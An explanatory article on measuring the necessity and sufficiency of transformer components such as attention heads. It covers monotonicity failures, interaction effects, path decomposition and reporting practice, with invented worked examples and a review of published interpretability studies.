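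The other columns show the AND and OR patterns at the level of whole circuits. Three neurons give "mirror" an F of 0.961, but removing them leaves C at 0.905, so they are sufficient but barely necessary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. For "cry", removing three neurons cuts the probability by at least four fifths, but reproducing the prediction takes 15. Like noising and denoising, C and F use different backgrounds: C is measured with the rest of the network running, and F with all neurons outside the circuit switched off.

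### Changing several components at once

If components acted independently on a measure, the effect of changing two of them would equal the sum of their separate effects. Yan, Wei and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on measures of gender bias in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026). They replaced the outputs of pairs of attention heads with outputs from a prompt with a different pronoun. For pairs of MLP layers, the replacement outputs came from a prompt with a word such as "man" in place of a profession such as "nurse". The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others.

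The joint effect of removing two components can be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate effects without any harm. If A and B form an AND gate, removing either or both has an effect of 1, so the joint effect is 1 less than the sum. If they form an OR gate, removing either has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, which is 1 more than the sum. The difference also depends on how effects are measured. Yan and colleagues use the factor by which an intervention changes the relative likelihood of two continuations, minus 1. If two heads independently double this relative likelihood, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it and have an effect of 3. A positive difference on this measure may therefore come from multiplication alone.

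Intervening on more heads can reduce the joint effect. On the WinoGender dataset, Yan and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.2-1B by their individual effects and intervened on the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The joint effect fell at every step, from 0.450 to 0.416, 0.400 and 0.366. For most of the other models they tested, it rose or stayed nearly level. The fall in Llama-3.2-1B doesn't necessarily mean that the heads interact, because the lower-ranked heads may have had opposite effects individually.

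Their own method searches for a whole set of components at once. It gives each component a number between 0 (no intervention) and 1 (full replacement), adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent, and penalises intermediate values to push each one towards a yes-or-no choice. In the same model, it found a set of 40% of the heads with an effect of 2.449, nearly seven times that of the 40% ranked highest individually. But at 10% of the heads, it did worse than ranking heads individually (0.366 against 0.450). Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best set, and WinoGender supplied only 44 prompts.

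These are average effects on bias, so we can't count the helped or harmed prompts from them. They do show that ranking heads by single-component scores can poorly predict the combined effect of a set of heads.

### Overdetermined and non-transitive causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these difficulties to old problems in the philosophy of causation. In one standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so neither throw was necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Similarly, when two heads form an OR gate, each has a PN of zero, although removing both makes the model fail.

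In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and says ordinary ablation would find the main head but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely and the measure can detect the difference. If the backup fully restores the right answer, PN is zero for the main head too.

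Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant causes in networks usually add to one another, so each is detectable. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues report may be examples, but a backup that starts working only after an ablation would also be labeled an OR gate.

Dependence is also not always transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Surviving depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but surviving did not depend on the boulder. A network could behave the same way if an early head writes a misleading signal and a later head detects and cancels it. Removing the later head makes the model answer incorrectly, but removing the early head does not, because there is then no misleading signal to cancel.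 The later head is necessary for the correct answer, and its cancelling depends on the early head, but the early head's own PN is zero.

So one can't multiply necessity scores along a path to get the necessity of its first component. Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence carries from A to C through B. In one version, A must be able to force B to take any of its values, and every path from A to C must run through B. Mueller argues that neurons, heads and features will seldom meet these conditions, because many units feed into B and many paths bypass it.

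A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final answer can therefore omit steps needed to explain it. Mueller shows this with Pythia 70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for the behaviour contained a fourth-layer feature that promotes the next number, but no edges leading into it. Mueller used that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer, and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the model's first layers detected particular numbers, later features detected lists of numbers, and others detected increasing sequences.

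Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links, searching over sets of components, and combining ablation with injection, which activates an inactive component. Combining the two interventions would catch simple OR gates, but it would still miss N in the rule "(A and not N) or B", because removing N from the full set or adding it to the empty set has no effect.

### Listing minimal sufficient sets

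Instead of scoring components one at a time, we can list the minimal sufficient sets for each prompt. A set is sufficient if it produces the right answer with the other components ablated, and minimal if no smaller set inside it does. The rule "A and B" has one such set, {A, B}. The rule "A or B" has two, {A} and {B}, which shows a redundancy that two PN scores of zero would hide.

On a monotone prompt, the model succeeds exactly when the components present include all of at least one listed set, so an ablation breaks the answer exactly when it removes at least one component from every listed set.

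Neither statement holds for "(A and not N) or B". Its minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, the same as for "A or B", but the set {A, N} fails, and the full group fails if B alone is removed. A correct list must also include absences, so for this prompt it has two entries, "A present and N absent" and "B present". Logicians call such minimal conditions prime implicants. The two entries also show two meanings of sufficiency, because B guarantees success whatever else is present, while A does so only if N is absent.

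The main difficulty is the number of sets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing every combination is practical only after a search has narrowed the candidates. Ten components require 1,024 runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model, and the same runs fully test monotonicity over those ten.

### Dividing PNS between paths

Scores for sets of components don't show how a component's effect reaches the answer. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (Kawakami and Tian, 2024) splits PNS into an indirect part, through a chosen intermediate variable (the mediator), and a direct part, through every other route. The mediator might be a later head that reads an earlier head's output.

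Each prompt needs three runs. The first has the earlier head present, the second has it absent, and the third is a hybrid in which the earlier head is absent but the later head's output comes from the first run. A helped prompt succeeds in the first run and fails in the second. If it also succeeds in the hybrid run, restoring the later head's output was enough, and the prompt counts towards the natural indirect PNS. If it fails in the hybrid run, it counts towards the natural direct PNS. The two parts always add up to PNS, and neither can be negative. Average direct and indirect effects can be negative, so their shares of the total can be hard to interpret.

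A fourth run gives a finer division. It keeps the earlier head present and gives the later head the output from the second run.

| Earlier head absent, later head's output as if present | Earlier head present, later head's output as if absent | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | The indirect path |
| Failure | Success | The direct path |
| Failure | Failure | Both paths |
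| Success | Success | Either path |

Kawakami and Tian's definitions use only the first column, so they count an AND of the two paths as direct and an OR as indirect. A large "direct" share therefore doesn't show that the direct path works by itself.

Kawakami and Tian also derive formulas for researchers who can't run the hybrid case on each individual. The derivation requires that no unmeasured factor distorts the relations between cause, mediator and outcome, and that a stronger form of monotonicity holds. Between any two combinations of the cause's state and the mediator's state, all the cases that change must change in the same direction, either from failure to success or from success to failure. Ordinary monotonicity compares only the first and second runs, so it can hold when this stronger condition fails.

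Let q be the success rate in the hybrid runs. If q lies between p0 and p1, the formulas reduce to

- natural indirect PNS = q − p0
- natural direct PNS = p1 − q.

The component from the paired-run example has 30 helped prompts, 10 harmed, 50 always right and 10 always wrong. If the hybrid run succeeds on 18 of the helped prompts, on all of the harmed and always-right prompts, and on none of the others, then q is 0.78. The true indirect and direct parts are 0.18 and 0.12, but the formulas give 0.18 and 0.02. The direct path helps on 12 prompts and harms on 10, and its formula measures only the difference. The formulas would therefore attribute 90% of PNS to the later head, when the correct share is 60%. A researcher with access to the network can count the hybrid runs and needs neither assumption.

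Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators*, extend the definitions to two mediators, M and N, where M also affects N. The cause can now reach the outcome directly, through M only, through N only, or through M and then N. Two hybrid runs determine which path each helped prompt is assigned to. The first removes the cause, restores M and lets N respond. If the model fails, the second run also gives N its value from the run with the cause present. If the model now succeeds, the prompt is assigned to the path through N only, and otherwise to the direct path. If the model succeeds in the first hybrid run, the second sets N back to its value from the run without the cause. If the model now fails, the prompt is assigned to the path through M and then N, and otherwise to the path through M only.

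The four parts again add up to PNS. But the number of paths doubles with each added mediator if every mediator affects all later ones. Ten mediators would give 1,024 paths, and with only 30 helped prompts, nearly all would be empty.

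## Reading and reporting scores when monotonicity fails

Many components probably harm at least a few prompts, so anyone who applies the monotonicity formulas needs to know how large the error can be. If h is the harmed share, the true scores are:

- PNS = (p1 − p0) + h
- PN = (p1 − p0) / p1 + h / p1
- PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) + h / (1 − p0)

The first term in each line is the monotonicity formula, and the second is the amount by which it is too low.

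Even a few harmed prompts can cause a large error when the divisor is small. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 prompts right with a component and 95 without it, and the component harms 2 prompts. The component must then help 4 of the 5 prompts that the ablated model gets wrong, so PS is 0.80, but the formula gives 0.40.

Under exogeneity, each formula is still a valid lower bound, so a researcher who knows only that p1 is 0.80 and p0 is 0.60 can report "a PN of at least 0.25" without assuming monotonicity. But a lower bound can't show that a component rarely matters, and it can't be used to rank two components, because the one with the smaller bound may have the higher PN.

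Without exogeneity, the formulas can also give values that are too high. Suppose a feature has no effect on the answers but is naturally active on easy prompts. If the model succeeds on 90% of the prompts where the feature is active and 50% of the others, the formula gives a PN of 0.44, although the true value is zero.

### Two heads with the same accuracy drop

The following two invented heads both have p1 = 0.80 and p0 = 0.60 on 100 prompts.

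| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 20 | 40 |
| Harmed | 0 | 20 |
| Always right | 60 | 40 |
| Always wrong | 20 | 0 |
| PNS | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| PN | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| PS | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of the intact model's failures that the head causes | 0 | 1.00 |

The formulas are correct for head A and give half the true value for head B.

Deleting either head A or head B cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%. If all errors matter equally, the two deletions are equally bad. But deleting head A breaks 20 answers and repairs none, while deleting head B breaks 40 and repairs 20.

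The difference matters more for editing. With head A, the intact model's 20 failures happen whether the head is on or off, so switching it off on selected prompts can't raise accuracy. Head B causes all 20 failures, so switching it off on just those prompts would raise accuracy to 100%. In general, switching a component on and off prompt by prompt can raise accuracy to at most p1 + h, so the harmed share is more useful for editing than PN or PS.

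Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a monitor runs the model with and without the head on new questions. The two runs disagree exactly on the helped and harmed prompts. With head A, they disagree on 20 prompts, and the intact model is right on all of them, so its errors are all among the 80 prompts where the runs agree. With head B, they disagree on 60 prompts, and the intact model is wrong on 20 of these but right whenever the runs agree. Flagging disagreements would therefore catch every error with head B and none with head A.

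### Predicting when a head does harm

An editor who wants to switch head B off on the right prompts needs a property that predicts whether the head will help or harm, and that can be checked before the correct answer is known.

*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports a split that meets only the first condition. In one test on a transformer that sorts inputs into two classes, the researchers ablated six heads that were dominant when the model correctly identified positive inputs. The ablated model correctly identified 257 fewer positive inputs but 50 more negative ones. So together the six heads helped on at least 257 positive inputs and hurt on at least 50 negative ones, which would be expected if they mainly push the model towards answering "positive". The true class predicts the direction of the effect, but it is also what the classifier is meant to predict, so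 someone editing the model couldn't use it on new inputs.

Usable properties include a prompt's length, its template, whether a name is repeated, and the activity of another component. One way to search for them is as follows:

1. Run labelled prompts with and without the head, and set aside the helped and harmed ones.
2. Look for a property that separates these two groups, for example with a small decision tree.
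3. Fix the rule, including any threshold.
4. Apply the rule to fresh prompts and count the helped and harmed prompts in each group.

Suppose this search finds that head B helps on short prompts and harms on long ones.

| Prompts | Helped | Harmed | Always right | Right with the head | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 short | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 40 long | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

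As with the head that boosts the last name mentioned, the formulas now work within each group and give the correct PN of 40/60 for the short prompts.

Step 4 needs fresh prompts because a search through many properties will often find a harmless-looking group by chance. Suppose a pilot study has only 4 harmed prompts, and each candidate property splits the prompts in half at random. The chance that all 4 fall on the same side, leaving no harmed prompts on the other, is 1 in 8. With 20 unrelated properties, the chance that at least one produces such a group is about 93%. If none of 60 fresh short prompts is harmed, the usual upper limit on the harmed share of short prompts is about 5%.

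The table also shows how much the accuracy drop depends on the mix of prompts. Head B raises accuracy by 67 percentage points on short prompts and lowers it by 50 on long ones. If fewer than about 43% of the prompts in ordinary use are short, deleting the head would improve accuracy there, even though it lowers accuracy on the test set. Head A doesn't carry this risk. If it harms no prompt of any kind in the test set, changing the proportions of those kinds can't make deleting it beneficial.

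### Should the harmed share affect decisions?

The same question has caused a dispute in medicine. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that doctors and patients should consider how many people a drug helps and harms, as well as its average effect. In their invented example, 49% of trial patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among women, 27% of those who choose it recover, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% recover whether or not they choose it.

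Combining the two sources gives exact values. The drug helps 28% of women and harms none, while it helps 49% of men and harms 21%. The recovery rates show the harm to men, since 70% of men recover when they choose for themselves but only 49% do when everyone takes the drug. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man faces a real risk. The women resemble head A and the men resemble head B.

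Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would choose whichever action gives the better expected outcome, based on what is known about the patient. If they knew only that the patient was a man, they would give him the drug, because 49% of men recover with it and 21% without it. A cautious doctor who treats only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm would withhold the drug from men, and fewer would recover. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

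Their argument is convincing when the choice is between treating everyone and treating no one. But both sides want to find out which men the drug harms. Mueller and Pearl calculate that a marker identifying those men would raise recovery to 70%, which is p1 + h. Dawid and Senn say it would be better to observe such a characteristic in the patient directly, and they show that this example already has one. Men in the example recover only if they get their choice of drug or no drug, so asking each man what he wants would achieve the full 70%.

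*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) objects that Mueller and Pearl used the survey data in their own analysis but not in the one they criticised. The paper proves that the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm, given the same data and Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions. In the example, giving the drug to men who would avoid it lowers their recovery rate from 70% to zero, which is an average effect within that group.

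The philosophical part of the dispute is about whether each patient has a fixed outcome under the treatment he didn't receive. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces it to Pearl's view that adding unobserved variables can make any probabilistic causal model deterministic, a view Dawid rejects. For a transformer, this matters only when outputs are sampled, because coupling the random draws adds an assumption of this kind.

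Dawid and Senn accept that in a fully deterministic and completely understood system, both outcomes are knowable and one should treat those who will benefit. A transformer meets this description only partly. On a new prompt, a researcher can compute the answer with and without head B but may not know which is correct. When the two answers differ, the intact model is right on 40 of 60 prompts, so the best choice is still the one with the better expected outcome.

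### Deleting a component and explaining an answer

Dawid and Senn's view suits the decision to delete a component, because a deletion applies to every later prompt. The decision depends on the model's accuracy with and without the component on the prompts it will receive. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found sets of attention heads whose removal improved accuracy on held-out questions. In SmolLM3, a small language model, removing the selected heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. The gains were 2.35 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 1.29 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For someone who uses the model only for similar arithmetic, the higher average accuracy is a good reason to delete the heads.

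These results also refute monotonicity for each set of heads, unless they are due to sampling error. On arithmetic, the selected heads harm performance on at least 13.1% of the questions and so cause at least 44% of the intact model's failures. The two rates alone are consistent with harm on as many as 29.6% of the questions, in which case the heads would also help on 16.5%.

That uncertainty matters if breaking a correct answer counts for more than repairing a wrong one. Mueller and Pearl describe a similar problem, unit selection, where a company assigns separate payoffs to people it would help, people it would harm, and people it wouldn't affect either way. They cite a result that experimental averages can't determine the total payoff when monotonicity fails. If a broken answer counts three times as much as a repaired one, the net effect of deleting the SmolLM3 heads could be anywhere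 from a gain of 13.1 to a loss of 19.9 repaired answers per hundred questions. A paired table of answers before and after deletion would give the exact figure.

Weighting broken answers more heavily needs a justification, however. Users who have built software around the model's current answers may suffer when a correct answer breaks, and that loss is an actual consequence of the change. Without such a reason, the heavier weight leads to the same mistake as the cautious doctor's rule.

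Explaining a single output differs from choosing between actions because the output already exists. If the model answered a question correctly, someone may want to know whether it would have done so without a particular head. An average effect doesn't show this, so Mueller and Pearl's approach fits better here. Anyone with access to the model can run that prompt without the head. Otherwise, they can use PN, the probability that a correct answer of this kind depended on the head, which is 0.25 for head A and 0.50 for head B.

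Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a documentation page from the same project as the circuit tests described earlier, gives a similar example. A head with an average patching score of 0.5 might contribute moderately on every input, or be decisive on half of them and irrelevant on the rest. The page proposes applying Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation to each input. This definition allows holding other components at chosen values while the head changes, so unlike PN, it can count a head as a cause even when a backup would have taken over. The project has not yet implemented this test.

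### How published studies use the formulas

Most papers that apply PN and PS to language models study how the models respond to different questions, not what their components do. *Beyond Surface Structure* tests whether 12 models respond to the core of a question or only to its wording. It takes questions that a model answered correctly and makes two altered versions of each. For "What is 50 times 20?", one version hides the number 50 and the other hides the word "is". The main score is the share of answers that change with the first version minus the share with the second.

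The paper proves that this score is a weighted combination of PN and PS if monotonicity holds. Monotonicity here means that no answer stays the same when the core of the question changes but changes when only the wording does. By Tian and Pearl's identity, the weighted combination equals PNS, so the score falls below PNS by exactly the share of questions that violate monotonicity. The paper assumes monotonicity without testing it, and one of its results counts against the assumption. Llama-3-8b's score was negative on Analytic Entailment, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper suggests that the model had not activated the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning did raise the score. But unless the negative score is due to sampling error, some questions must also violate monotonicity.

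The positive scores are still lower bounds on PNS when monotonicity fails, so they still support the conclusion that most of the models respond to the core of a question. Comparisons between models require monotonicity, because a model with a lower score may have a higher PNS if it has more violations. The researchers altered the same questions in both ways, so they could have counted the violations directly.

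*Does Reasoning Emerge?*, by González and Nori, compares the true PN and PS for simple mathematical problems with the values implied by a language model's answers. One problem asks how divisibility by 3 affects divisibility by 6 for the numbers from 1 to 400. A number is divisible by 6 only if it is divisible by 3 and even, so this is an AND rule and monotonicity holds. The true PN is 1 and the true PS is 0.50, and GPT-4's answers gave 0.984 and 0.505.

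Another problem concerns how the parity of one integer affects the parity of a sum of three, with each integer between 1 and 8. The sum's parity is the exclusive-or of the integers' parities, so changing one integer from odd to even turns half of the sums from odd to even and the other half from even to odd. Over all 512 combinations, an even sum is equally common whether that integer is odd or even, so the monotonicity formulas that the paper uses for its true values give a PN and PS of zero. Counting gives 1 for both, because changing the integer's parity always changes the sum's.

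With a target of zero, the comparison can't distinguish a model that determines parity correctly from one that doesn't use the integer. González and Nori report that GPT-2, the weakest of their three main models, had an accurate PN on this problem, which would be less impressive if the target was zero. They also measure how often each model answers the hypothetical questions incorrectly, which would reveal a model that doesn't use the integer.

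The formula also explains much of the sensitivity to errors that they report. When they randomly changed 5% of the hypothetical answers in the divisibility problem, the estimated PN fell to between 0.5 and 0.9. Of the 400 numbers, 66 are divisible by 6, and none would be if they were not divisible by 3. Changing 5% of the 400 answers creates about 20 false positives, so the formula gives (66 − 20)/66, or 0.70. But only about 3 of those errors affect the 66 numbers divisible by 6, so counting number by number would give about 0.95. At an error rate of 20%, the formula gives −0.21, while counting would still give 0.80.

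Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, test whether models can combine causal effects along the steps of a problem. They state that PNS equals the average effect only when the data-generating process makes the outcome monotonic in the cause. This is a sounder use of the assumption, because people who invent a problem can make sure that it is monotonic. That doesn't guarantee that a model's answers about the problem are monotonic too.

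*Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) lists five explanation methods that use necessity or sufficiency, but all score parts of a model's input. *Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024) comes closer to scoring components because it scores learned features. It estimates their PNS as the difference between two observed success rates, assuming exogeneity and monotonicity. Its version of monotonicity allows effects in either direction as long as the direction is the same for every case, so a negative difference would not refute that assumption.

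Studies of attention heads seem not to use the formulas by name, although the Necessity Score of Barez and colleagues can be equivalent to the PN formula. More often, they draw conclusions about necessity directly from average effects. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls three types of head "both sufficient and necessary" for a rule-inference task. As the researchers ablated more of the highest-scoring heads of each type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In control runs with low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to ablate almost every head to get the same result. Once p0 is zero, the group's PN is 1 whether or not monotonicity holds, but it doesn't follow that each head in the group is necessary.

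Some studies already have the data for a paired table. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ablated growing sets of heads, compared them with random sets of the same size, and defined a logit difference for every prompt under each condition. Comparing these values with the intact model's would show which prompts changed from success to failure and which from failure to success.

### What to report

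A score for a component should come with the following information:

- Both states of the component, including the exact replacement value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, interprets large effects of zero ablation only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal". Its researchers had found it hard to construct a suitable mean, because their mathematical prompts varied so much in length and content.
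- The success criterion, including which answers the model could choose from and any threshold.
- The paired table of helped, harmed, always-right and always-wrong prompts. If only averages are available, the report should give p1, p0 and the range for each score, narrowed by a limit on harm if there is independent evidence for one.
- The harmed share with an interval, and the number of prompts that the intact model got wrong, since only those could reveal harm.
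- The background, meaning whether the rest of the network ran on a clean or corrupted prompt and whether later components could respond to the ablation.

For head B, this could take three sentences: "We replaced the head's output with its mean over 1,000 other prompts and recomputed the later layers. On 100 uncorrupted prompts, this reduced top-token accuracy from 80% to 60% by breaking 40 answers and repairing 20; the other 40 were right in both runs, and none were wrong in both. The head has a PN of 0.50 and a PS of 1.00, and it harms 20% of prompts (95% interval 13% to 29%), which were the only prompts the intact model got wrong."
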